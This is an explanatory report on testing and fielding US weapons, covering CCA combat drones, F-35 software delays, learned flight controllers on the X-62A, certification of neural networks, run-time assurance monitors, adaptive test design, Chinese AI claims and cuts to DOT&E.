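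In July 2026 the Pentagon asked industry for long-range strike weapons that cost less than $250,000 each and could be ready to demonstrate within three months (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon calls for cheaper long-range strike weapons*). Few companies could design, build and fly a missile from scratch in that time, so the deadline favours companies that already have one nearly ready to fly. AI might let more companies compete.

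At that price, the missiles for the 22 flights that would probably expose a fault that occurs in one flight in ten would cost at most $5.5 million, compared with about $900 million for missiles like Dark Eagle. But a $250,000 weapon is still hundreds of times more expensive than an FPV drone, and it flies too far to test in a field behind the trenches. Like the Blackbeard missile, it needs a range with a long safety zone.

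A demonstration also doesn't show how long a weapon will last in storage. This seldom matters to Ukrainian units, which fire most drones soon after receiving them, but a peacetime force may keep its missiles in a warehouse for ten years. To find out whether batteries, seals and rocket fuel will last that long, the Pentagon has to store samples and wait, or rely on accelerated life tests.

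## Autonomous combat aircraft, software updates and learned flight control

Ukrainian workshops can change a drone's software within days, partly because they lose only a few cheap aircraft if a version is bad. The US Air Force wants to update much larger drones, its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), almost as freely. These uncrewed jets carry missiles, fly alongside fighters and take orders from a fighter pilot. The two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. If most improvements to such a weapon come as software, physical testing might delay only its first version.

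### From contract to missile shot

The table gives the main dates, with the months since the contract in brackets.

| Event | YFQ-42A | YFQ-44A |
|---|---|---|
| Contract for test aircraft | April 2024 | April 2024 |
| First flight | August 2025 (16) | October 2025 (18) |
| First flight under another company's mission software | February 2026 (22) | February 2026 (22) |
| Production contract | June 2026 (26) | June 2026 (26) |
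| First missile shot | November 2026 (31) | July 2026 (27) |
| First large exercise | December 2026 (32) | December 2026 (32) |

Anduril's and General Atomics' drones both flew within 18 months of the contract, while the B-21 took eight years. Anduril counts 556 days from a "clean-sheet design" to the first flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. That count starts in April 2024, but in 2023 Anduril had bought a company already designing the drone. General Atomics had also flown a closely related aircraft, the XQ-67A, before it won the contract.

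The drones also have no cockpit, so they don't need an ejection seat, the part that delayed the T-7A longest. The Air Force can accept a crash more easily when nobody is on board.

Software was already limiting the schedule before the first flights. The Aviationist's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Flies for the First Time* (2025) notes that the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A were both supposed to fly by the end of that summer. Anduril missed the date. It had decided that the YFQ-44A would fly semi-autonomously from the first take-off, without a remote pilot at the controls, which took extra development time, according to DroneXL (2025). Its engineers expected to make up the time in testing. The YFQ-44A fired a missile four months before the YFQ-42A, but a crash had grounded the YFQ-42A for six weeks that year.

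In weapons testing, the YFQ-44A first carried inert missiles so that engineers could measure how it handled. They then checked the data link between aircraft and missile in a simulated environment before firing a missile, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said in February that every other aircraft test program took the same approach, FlightGlobal reported.

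The two shots that the Air Force calls live-fire tests showed that a missile could leave the aircraft safely at one speed and height, but not whether the drones can destroy anything. Both missiles flew at digital targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), and the one fired in July was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

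Aerospace America reports that CCA is going from design to initial production in under three years, while traditional aircraft often take 15 to 20. But the longer figure covers the time until the first aircraft is fielded, and the Air Force expects to field CCA towards the end of the decade. If that means 2029, the program will have taken about five years from contract to service, still less than half of GAO's 12-year average for major programs.

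The drone program is moving toward fielding partly through concurrency, ordering production before testing is finished. The production contracts came four months early, and the first missile shot came after them. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that a pilot in an F-22, the first type of fighter meant to direct the drones, did not control one from the cockpit until October.

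On 3 December two drones of each type were on their way from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes an officer from the unit working out how to use them. He wanted to learn whether pilots would trust the drones, whether the radio works, and whether the button for marking a target works. Testing a single drone would not answer these questions, because they concern a whole force of aircraft.

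### Separate software for flying and fighting

Each drone has two layers of software. Flight autonomy keeps it stable and under control. Mission autonomy is "essentially the pilot in the seat", as one officer put it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. It translates a human's order into turns, climbs and attacks, and passes them to the flight layer as commands.

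The government owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), the standard for connecting the mission layer to the flight layer. Any compliant mission software should work with any compliant aircraft. Because the mission layer can reach the control surfaces only through the flight layer, a company should be able to change the software's tactics without having to show again that the aircraft is safe to fly.

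On 24 February 2026 a YFQ-44A flew a series of tests under Shield AI's mission software, switched to Anduril's in mid-air and repeated them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, the software architecture is officially meant to allow frequent updates without putting airworthiness at risk.

Estimates differ on how quickly software can be moved to a new aircraft. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a page promoting the standard, gives an estimate of hours instead of months. A Shield AI official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that integrating software with a new aircraft takes weeks. Both may be right if the estimate of hours refers to loading software that engineers have already adapted.

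The same official said there was not enough time to flight-test every combination, so the Air Force paired each supplier with one aircraft for real flights and had it fly the other in simulation. Three suppliers have been competing since June in two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to pick a main one by summer 2027, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Three software programs and two aircraft make six combinations, and each needs new flights after a substantial update. Easy software changes may therefore create a queue for test aircraft, as faster missile design could create one for wind tunnels.

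The separation does not protect against a fault in the flight layer. On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* confirms that the autopilot was part of the flight layer. Flights resumed within about six weeks, after a joint safety review and a software fix. That is quick after the total loss of an aircraft, but far slower than the daily updates the Air Force hopes to make to the mission layer.

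The two layers are also less separate than they appear in the diagram. An aircraft's weight and balance change with its fuel load and with every missile it carries or releases, so a new weapon affects the flight layer even if the software that decides how to use it is in the other layer.

### The F-35's new computers

The F-35 shows how software can delay the fielding of a weapon. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) gives the fighter new main computers, memory and cockpit displays, which it needs for a large set of improvements called Block 4. TR-3 was originally due in April 2023, according to Defense One (2025). At first it was only supposed to run the software that older F-35s already used, with new abilities to follow.

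That software did not work properly on the new computers. From July 2023 the armed forces refused to accept TR-3 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin parked them as they came off the line. A year later the forces began accepting them for training, with a reduced version of the software that switched off combat functions older jets already had, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report. By the end of September 2025 the forces had received 158 TR-3 aircraft, nearly a fifth of all American F-35s delivered, and none could fight, according to DOT&E's next report. They still could not fight in June 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's article *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025*.

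Block 4 as a whole is at least five years late and more than $6 billion over its original estimate, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). The program has tried to fix software for the older computers while writing software for the new ones, and DOT&E concluded that it could not do both at once.

DOT&E's figures for the older computers show the test-and-fix loop getting worse. An iteration is one test version of the software, and the last column is the number of months divided by the number of iterations.

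| Software release | Iterations planned | Iterations needed | Months from first test flight to release | Months per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 | 1.9 |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 1.6 |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | More than 45 | About 3.5 |

Operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08 during fiscal 2025. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate regression testing. AI could help a lot by writing thousands of laboratory tests and rerunning them after every change, but it would need good records of what goes wrong in the air. F-35 pilots sometimes have to restart the mission systems in flight, and DOT&E found that the maintenance system does not log these restarts and that pilots underreport them.

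The shortage of test aircraft is another constraint, and faster programming would not fix it. The program has to equip twelve aircraft to have eight ready for most operational test missions, and late funding and contracts have made it difficult to get even eight.

Like CCA, the F-35 separates its flight software from its mission software, which is why a pilot can restart the mission systems while the aircraft keeps flying. That separation did not prevent the F-35's delays, because most of the trouble was in the mission systems, in the connections between computers, sensors and weapons. CCA has real advantages in its simpler aircraft, common standard and competing suppliers. But its mission software has so far had much less to connect, and each new sensor or weapon will bring it closer to the integration problems that delayed the F-35.

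### Learned pilots in a modified F-16

CCA's mission software can include hand-written rules and parts that learn from data. The best-known flights of learned controllers were on the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School modified to imitate other aircraft.

The controllers came out of Air Combat Evolution, a program of the research agency DARPA. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which software plays a huge number of simulated fights and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. In August 2020, software trained this way beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. It had its opponent's exact position at every moment, and it made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in real training.

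Learned controllers first flew the X-62A in December 2022, 28 months after that victory. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator. Such differences are to be expected because simulators get details such as drag, sensor delay and control response slightly wrong. Software trained on millions of simulated runs may have learned to depend on those errors. Developers can reduce this risk by randomly varying these details during training, so that the controller has to cope with a range of values, but they still need flights to find out whether the real aircraft lies within that range.

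In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. The pilots began with defensive exercises and worked up to head-on passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the learned controller, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. The Air Force has not published who won.

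Over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or almost 5,000 per flight. By comparison, Air Force experts expected each new version of the T-7A's flight control software to take about six months.

The X-62A program could move that fast because the aircraft's safety did not depend on the new software. If the learned controller exceeded a limit, the aircraft could fall back on ordinary F-16 controls, which had decades of testing, and the crew could also take over. The trials took place in reserved airspace with agreed rules and no live weapons. An operational drone can use a similar fallback, but it has no pilots on board to notice a problem that the limits do not cover.

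*AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes how Frank Kendall sat in the front seat in May 2024 while AI software chased a crewed jet at over 550 miles an hour. Kendall had called digital design over-hyped a year earlier, but he has been much more positive about AI pilots. This July he said machines could outperform human operators in some situations (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* reports that the Air Force has also put autonomy software into three converted F-16s to reduce the risk for CCA.

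### Why ordinary certification does not fit

Certifiers judge ordinary flight software largely by how engineers wrote it. The main civil standard, DO-178C, which many military programs also use, calls for engineers to trace each requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. For example, if one requirement is that the landing gear must not retract while the wheels carry the aircraft's weight, a reviewer can find the few lines of code that read the switch that detects weight on the wheels, and the test that checks that the gear stays down when the switch is on.

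The standard also requires test coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have run. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome. If a line never runs during testing, either a test is missing or the line has no purpose.

Tracing code to requirements and measuring test coverage both reveal little about a neural network. Its code is short and repetitive: it multiplies the inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, of which there may be millions. Training sets them, and nobody chooses any of them by hand, so no particular group of weights corresponds to a requirement about, say, the landing gear. One test can run nearly every line of the code, so a network tested on a single picture of a runway may reach full coverage and still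 fail on a second picture.

Testers also cannot try every input. A grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has about 10^24,000 possible versions. Testers have to use a sample, and their conclusion is only as good as the match between that sample and what the aircraft will encounter.

The effects of an update are also harder to predict in a learned controller. When engineers change ten lines of ordinary code, they can often work out which functions the change might affect and concentrate regression testing there. Retraining can change every weight, so an improvement in one situation may bring back a fault in another.

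The commander of the Air Force's experimental Collaborative Combat Aircraft unit hopes to ask a large language model after each flight why the autonomy acted as it did. That would help pilots learn how the software behaves. But a certifier could not accept the model's answers in place of the missing evidence trail, because a fluent explanation may not give the real cause.

For small neural networks, mathematical proof can sometimes replace testing on sampled inputs. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 artificial neurons, over whole ranges of inputs. This works when someone can write the requirement in numbers, such as a distance and a closing speed, but nobody has a formula for whether a vehicle is a school bus. The proofs also become much harder as networks grow, though better automated provers may make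 it possible to verify larger ones.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Without a trail through the code, a developer might try to show that a controller is safe simply by flying it. The formula that made the Ford's arresting gear so hard to prove applies here too. With λ as the number of failures per hour, T as the hours flown, and 95% confidence instead of 90%, it becomes

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0/T

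Under the rule of three, a system that runs for T hours without a failure probably has a true failure rate below 3/T per hour. Regulators want failures that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show that from testing alone, a developer would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night.

A combat drone can meet a lower standard because nobody is aboard. The table uses a fleet of 150 drones, roughly the number the Air Force plans to buy by the end of the decade, and an invented figure of 200 flight hours a year for each.

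| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 150 drones |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 1 year |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 10 years |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 100 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 100,000 years |

The first row may be good enough for a drone that the Air Force can accept losing occasionally. But every substantial retraining restarts the count of flight hours, so a fleet that updates its controller each month would collect only 2,500 hours on each version. Simulated hours are easy to accumulate and could make up the shortfall where the simulator is accurate, but no number of them will reveal a fault that the simulator cannot represent.

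Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing can't show that even ordinary software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. Regulators accept such software because of how engineers developed and reviewed it, and because backup systems cover many failures. A neural network lacks most of the evidence that comes from development and review, so its developers rely more on backup systems.

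### A monitor that takes over

Run-time assurance pairs the learned controller with a simple, trusted monitor and a backup controller. When the learned controller is about to break a safety limit, the monitor switches control to the backup. Engineers certify the monitor and the backup by the usual methods and assume the learned controller could issue any command.

Engineers first set the limits, such as a minimum height, a minimum distance from other aircraft and a maximum load on the wings. In flight, the monitor reads the aircraft's position and speed many times a second, preferably from sensors that the learned controller cannot affect. Each time, it calculates whether the backup could still keep the aircraft within the limits if it took over a moment later. The learned controller keeps flying if the backup could; otherwise, the backup takes over until the danger has passed and then hands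 control back.

Take a drone diving at an angle γ and a speed v. The backup needs t seconds to react and can then pull up at n times the force of gravity. Assuming a steady speed, it needs a height of no more than about

H = vt sin γ + v²(1 − cos γ)/((n − 1)g)

A drone diving at 250 metres per second and 45 degrees loses 177 metres during a one-second delay before the backup acts and 467 metres during a 5g pull-out, or 644 metres in all. With a safety margin of 100 metres, the monitor takes over at 744 metres. Above that height, the monitor does not restrict the learned controller, and its makers can replace it every day without changing the calculation.

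The calculation also depends on the monitor having the right weight for the drone. If the drone is heavier than the monitor's figure and can pull only 4g, it needs 799 metres and hits the ground. The April crash came from the same kind of mistake, a wrong weight in the part of the software that everything else depended on. Engineers therefore still have to fly pull-outs with different loads, but only when the aircraft or its weapons change. This saves test time because they don't have to repeat the flights for each software update.

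The Air Force already uses an automatic safety system to override human pilots, who, like learned flight controllers, cannot be certified by checking code line by line. Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16 compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls up at the last moment if the pilot does not. It has saved more than a dozen pilots, many of whom had lost consciousness or become disoriented.

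Wide margins make the monitor interrupt often, and an enemy may learn to chase the drone towards the ground until its backup takes over, but narrow margins leave less room for a bad sensor reading. Limits can also conflict, as when the only way to miss a hill is to turn towards another aircraft. Some situations, such as an engine failure at low height, have no safe backup.

### Choosing a target

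A monitor can check only what someone can state as a limit and measure in flight, such as a height of 744 metres. To tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck, it would need another learned program with the same weaknesses. If an enemy paints a decoy well enough to fool the drone's camera, the drone may attack it while staying within every flight limit.

Engineers can still limit when the aircraft fires. A monitor could block a shot outside a set area, after a set time or without a human's approval. For CCA, the Air Force has a person decide whether to release a missile, and the drone carries out the attack within limits that person sets, according to Air Data News. But the person may be relying on the drone's own sensors to identify the target, and if those sensors are wrong, the approval adds less protection than it seems to.

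A drone can stay within safe flight limits and still use bad tactics, such as arriving late, wasting its missiles or leading its fighters into an ambush. Finding such faults takes operational testing, and each update to the tactics calls for more of it.

### Rules still catching up

Under MIL-HDBK-516C, the Pentagon's December 2014 handbook of airworthiness criteria, developers are expected to show that safety-critical software meets its requirements. The handbook has no separate criteria for a component that learned its behaviour from data. A program can fit a learned controller into this scheme by using run-time assurance, because the certified parts are then conventional.

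SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing ARP6983, the main attempt at a common standard for learned components. The joint group began in 2019, and the standard was still a draft in 2025. It deals first with components that finish learning before they enter service, so that certifiers have a fixed version to judge.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has gone furthest in describing what could replace tracing through the code. In its March 2024 guidance, the agency asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that the training data represent the conditions of use, that the developers controlled the training and that the network performs well on data it has not seen. In November 2025 it proposed formal rules based on such ideas. The agency regulates civil aircraft, and its guidance deferred coverage of reinforcement learning,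 the method used in the X-62A's dogfights.

In December 2024, the Pentagon issued DoDM 5000.101, which covers operational and live-fire tests of systems that use AI or act autonomously, alongside the manual on simulations that applies to the F-35's simulator. Under DoDM 5000.101, testing continues as the software and its data change.

Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, limits how freely software can be updated more than any of these. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A weapon that attacks only targets a person has selected can avoid that review, but it still needs realistic testing.

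After a change to the system, the directive calls for regression testing, automated where possible, to check that safety features still work and to identify new behaviours, each of which then needs further tests. This is manageable for ordinary code because engineers can list the states a program can be in. They have no such list for a retrained network, so someone will have to decide how much its behaviour must change before the drones need new range tests.

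## AI tools for planning, running and analysing tests

Software that developers retrain every month will give test teams more to do, and they probably won't get many more people. Cloys's *AFTC modernizes test with next-gen data ecosystem* reports that Christopher Hereford, who leads digital engineering at the Air Force Test Center, expects little growth in staff and hopes AI will make up for the shortage. The centre runs flight tests at Edwards and at Eglin in Florida, and operates the Arnold wind tunnels. So far its AI tools mainly save time on documents. Methods that could reduce the number of flights are mostly still in research.

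### From the test plan to the report

Before a flight, engineers must write a test plan, analyse the hazards and set out how they will collect data. The centre's AI Flight Test Assistant (AFTA) writes first drafts of these documents and of the technical reports that follow. In *From weeks to minutes*, Cloys describes an operational tester who needed a set of test measures, the quantities by which testers judge a system. Writing them by hand used to take more than 20 hours, but AFTA produced a draft in under two hours, with less than five minutes of the tester's own time. More than 800 people across the service are trying the tool.

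Engineers must still review and correct every draft, and Cloys gives no figure for how long that takes. Reviewing a hazard analysis may take the longest, because reviewers must look for missing hazards, which are harder to spot than wrong sentences. The effect on the schedule also depends on what else the team is waiting for. Saving 18 hours on a document would have helped the T-7A's testers, who ran short of test points because of a backlog of analysis, but not the Dark Eagle team during the two years in which no missile flew.

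Secrecy limits where such tools can be used. In a sponsored article in TWZ, the test commander at Edwards said his team had a language model approved for sensitive but unclassified information. That approval would not cover the B-21's classified test data.

The centre has a scheduling web application called LIFTT, which lets everyone in a large exercise see the current plan. Participants used to rely on email and static documents on shared drives. Cloys does not describe LIFTT as AI or say how much time it saves.

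In flight testing, AI is more often the subject of a test than a tool for running it. In one recent experiment, an AI agent used live infrared data to steer the X-62A towards other aircraft. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the school ran two accelerated X-62A test programs in parallel, which shortens the schedule but doesn't reduce the number of flights.

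After landing, the first problem is moving the data. Hereford called getting 100 gigabytes from an aircraft at Edwards to Eglin or a contractor a "painful scab". He expects a searchable store for classified data to save at least four hours per delivery, and sometimes days. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the transfer itself would take a little over two hours, so most of a delay of several days must have other causes, such as security procedures or slower connections. The remedy is mainly better networks and storage. AI can then speed up the analysis, but only once the data have arrived. (Northrop says its engineers already check the B-21's performance during the flight.)

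### Using data that testers used to throw away

Test pilots traditionally hold an exact speed and height while instruments record, and engineers discard data from outside a narrow tolerance. The practice arose partly because aircraft could once store little data. Recorders now run for the whole flight, but *Data-Driven Aerospace Engineering* (2020) noted that engineers still analysed most data one condition at a time and left much of it unused. The Air Force Test Pilot School's *RFA #2*, a call for research partners, says narrow tolerances and overly cautious test points slow the purchase of new aircraft.

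Harp, Ott and colleagues (2025) worked with the school on an alternative, described in *Physics-informed Gaussian Processes for Safe Envelope Expansion*. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every flight condition. The uncertainty is small near conditions that pilots have flown and grows further away. Because the model can learn from any part of a flight, pilots don't have to hit fixed test points or repeat them.

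The team tried this on a real T-38, the trainer that the T-7A will replace. They deliberately started with a model of a different aircraft, the A-7E attack jet, and used the flight data to correct it. After one flight of gentle rollercoaster manoeuvres, their estimates of how the T-38's nose responds to the controls agreed with sixty years of earlier measurements about as well as those measurements agreed with one another. *A Data-Based Architecture for Flight Test* (2025) describes using the results to check the aircraft against MIL-STD-1797B, the military standard for flying qualities.

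This is the best evidence so far that AI methods could reduce real flying, because the model had to find an answer that was already known. However, the T-38 behaves smoothly in gentle manoeuvres. A model that assumes smooth behaviour could miss an abrupt problem, such as the T-7A's wing rock, that occurs between two flown conditions.

### Covering 1,024 combinations with 16 tests

Suppose engineers want to know how an aircraft shakes at four speeds, four heights, four angles of attack, four fuel loads and four numbers of missiles. Testing every combination would take 4⁵, or 1,024, tests. If a fault appears whenever two particular settings coincide, such as top speed and a full tank, the team can find it by testing every pair of settings at least once. There are ten pairs of factors with 16 pairings each, or 160 in total, and each test covers ten of them. A standard design called an orthogonal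 array covers all 160 in 16 tests. A larger one covers every combination of three settings in 64 tests.

| The fault appears when | Found by 16 tests | Found by 64 tests | Found by 1,024 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two particular settings coincide | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three coincide | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Four coincide | 6% | 25% | 100% |
| All five coincide | 2% | 6% | 100% |

The percentages assume that the fault appears every time the settings that trigger it are tested, and that the engineers chose the right five factors. If the fault depends on a sixth factor, such as rain, even 1,024 tests on dry days will miss it.

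Engineers who want to predict the amount of shaking, and not just find a fault, can run fewer tests by assuming that the shaking follows a smooth curve. For five factors, a curve with a constant, a slope and a bend for each factor, and a term for the combined effect of each pair has 21 unknown numbers. About 30 well-chosen tests would estimate them and leave a few measurements for checking the fit. Statisticians have planned tests this way for decades without AI.

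### Choosing the next test from the last result

An adaptive design starts with a small set like this and uses the results to choose what to test next. *Development and Realization of Validation Benchmarks* (2020) gives the general rule, which is to consider every result each possible test might produce, weight each result by its likelihood, and pick the test with the most useful expected outcome.

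With a Gaussian process, the team first fits the model to the results so far. Suppose the model's uncertainty about the shaking is 10 units everywhere before any flight. After one precise measurement, the uncertainty at another condition falls to

u = 10 × √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ measures how closely the model expects the two conditions to agree. For a close neighbour with ρ = 0.9, u falls to 4.4. For a distant condition with ρ = 0.3, it is still 9.5, so the team flies there next, adds the result and calculates again.

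The team also needs a rule for when to stop testing. If the aircraft must stay below 100 units and the model predicts 85 at the worst condition, then with u at 10 the 95% range reaches about 105, so testing continues. With u at 4.4, the range reaches only about 94, and the team can stop if the range at every other condition is also below 100.

The formula for u does not include the measured value. Even if a flight gives an unexpected result, the calculated uncertainty around it falls just as much, unless engineers re-estimate ρ. An adaptive program can therefore stop early because the calculated uncertainty is low, even when the measurements disagree with the model. Engineers can guard against this by using just a few flights to test conditions where the calculated uncertainty is already low.

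### An F-16 simulator and a fuel budget

The most informative test condition may be a poor choice on a real flight because the aircraft burns fuel reaching it. Bostock, Pruitt-Kennett and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, had a pilot fly a simulated F-16 while software chose the manoeuvres. In each manoeuvre, the pilot pulled the nose up and pushed it down at a set speed and load. There were 144 combinations of speed and load, eight of which the aircraft could not hold. Every flight had ten manoeuvres, and the first three were always the same.

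The researchers compared three ways of choosing the seven manoeuvres. A tree search simulated 680 sequences before each choice and looked two manoeuvres ahead. A "greedy" method chose the single manoeuvre expected to remove the most uncertainty. The third method followed a fixed test card, which is the usual practice. The pilot flew eight flights with each method, and the table gives the averages.

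| Method | Uncertainty removed | Fuel burned (lb) | Uncertainty removed per 1,000 lb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.342 | 753 | 0.454 |
| Greedy | 0.317 | 929 | 0.341 |
| Fixed card | 0.358 | 1,667 | 0.215 |

The tree search removed about twice as much uncertainty per pound of fuel as the fixed card, but the card removed slightly more for the same number of manoeuvres. Bostock and colleagues consider the fuel figure more relevant because real test flights usually continue until fuel or time runs out.

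The comparison probably overstates the software's advantage. The card called for two accelerations to Mach 1 because it ordered the manoeuvres from gentle to hard. Flying the same seven manoeuvres in order of speed would have saved fuel without any AI. Test teams build up gradually for safety, but the software's scoring gave no credit for this, though it counted information, fuel and changes of speed. The study also measured how certain the model's predictions became, but not whether they were right.

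### Searching a simulation for failures

Adaptive search works best where a crash is harmless. Flutter is a vibration in which the airflow and the wing's own movement reinforce each other, and it can tear an aircraft apart. Suppose there are 1,024 possible speeds and flutter begins at one of them. A computer can simulate the middle speed, discard half the range and repeat, finding the boundary in ten runs. A test pilot can't start at the middle speed, because it might be far beyond the boundary.

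*How the elastic axis folds the transonic flutter boundary* (2026) applies a more elaborate search to a simulated wing near the speed of sound. The search covers 51 Mach numbers and 96 values of a second speed measure, or 4,896 conditions. After 16 starting runs, the software picks eight more at a time where its prediction of the wing's stability is most uncertain. A condition with even odds of stability has an uncertainty score of 0.69, and one with odds of 99 to 1 scores 0.06, so the runs concentrate along the stability boundary. Ten such rounds would bring the total to 96 runs, or 2% of the conditions. Adding a third factor, the position of the axis about which the wing twists, raises the number of conditions to 102,816 but the number of starting runs only from 16 to 24.

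Simulations can also estimate the chance of failing a certification test. *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases* (2022) describes repeated simulations of an American civil test in which an aircraft must keep enough roll control after an engine fails. Each run varied the aerodynamic data within their margin of error, and the share of runs in which the aircraft failed gave an estimate of the chance of failing the real test. A team could use that figure to decide whether to redesign a rudder before building it.

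Guided search matters most for rare failures. If one run in 100,000 fails, random trials would need about 230,000 runs for a 90% chance of producing at least one failure. A search that moves towards near misses may need far fewer. Both methods find failures in the simulated aircraft, so engineers still have to check whether the real aircraft shares them. A guided search can also exploit errors in the simulator, just as an AI pilot trained in it can.

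### The Chinese reports of months instead of years

Reports in 2026 said that Chinese defence scientists had used AI simulation and automated testing to cut weapon development from years to months. These reports originated with a South China Morning Post story of 27 May. *AI is massively increasing China's new weapon development speed*, a university summary of that story from Observatorio Global UDLAP, says the underlying study concerns bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn smoothly.

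Researchers at Chongqing University built ChatBearing, a system that connects language models to engineering calculators and a database of several thousand bearings. It calculates loads, selects a bearing and predicts its life. When they tried it on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines, and on electric cars, design time fell from several hours to under three minutes and the total weight of the bearings dropped. The researchers published the work in the Chinese defence journal *Acta Armamentarii*. The paper's summary does not mention any weapon that took months instead of years to develop, or any automated test program.

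The time saved is small compared with the time needed to prove a bearing's life. A 5,000-hour test takes about seven months. The life of a ball bearing falls roughly with the cube of the load, so doubling the load would cut the test to 26 days, as long as the extra load did not cause a different kind of failure. According to the summary, language models are largely kept out of China's classified weapons work, and many such experiments remain exploratory.

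ITBear's *AI赋能科研新突破* (2026), on a Chinese technology site, reports a claim by a Beijing institute that applies AI to science that it cut the time between having an idea for a rocket engine and checking it on real hardware to two weeks. That would include at least one physical test, but the test could be a short firing of a small engine, which is far less than the testing needed to qualify an engine for a missile.

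Other evidence on how fast China is moving is mixed. Chen's *AI on its way to replacing humans in hypersonic weapon design* described an earlier system that trained itself to analyse wind tunnel experiments, which would help with a growing volume of data. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that many Chinese military requests for AI set deadlines of three to six months, but these were mostly small contracts, which suggests they were for prototypes and experiments. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reported that Chinese experts worried their military's testing and evaluation practices were not robust enough.

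### Flights, ranges and the decision to take a risk

Adaptive design reduces the number of conditions a team must try, but it can't replace repetition. The Ford's arresting gear would still need its 38,000 landings without a failure, however well software chose the conditions.

The method also helps least in programmes that can run few tests. Software that picks the next manoeuvre in seconds is useful on an aircraft that can fly seven in an hour, but Dark Eagle's engineers have had months between flights to plan the next one. The missile also has to keep to the route that range staff have cleared, so software can't redirect it in flight to a more informative test condition.

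Software can help choose where to shoot a wing in a live-fire test, but the shot damages the wing, so the team needs another one for the next shot. Officials may accept fewer shots if they have good damage models, but they then rely on those models for the damage they did not measure.

Test flights can also kill people. In June 2026, a B-52 crashed during a test flight at Edwards, killing all eight men aboard, three of them civilians (Associated Press, *Military officials identify all 8 victims of fiery B-52 crash*, 2026). Even if a model estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing an aircraft at the next test point, a commander still has to decide whether to trust that estimate and whether the data are worth the risk to the crew.

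## The cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office

Law and policy account for some of the time weapons spend in testing, and officials can remove that part. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to do so in May 2025, when he cut the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, by about half. He said the cuts would get weapons to troops faster. So far nobody has published evidence that they have, or identified a faulty weapon that reached troops because of them.

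### The Bradley and the live-fire law

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. Accounts differ on which weapons prompted the decision. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) names the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) names the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry. The Army had no complete test program for the Bradley until late in its development, and the vehicle missed its targets for weight, water crossing and troop capacity.

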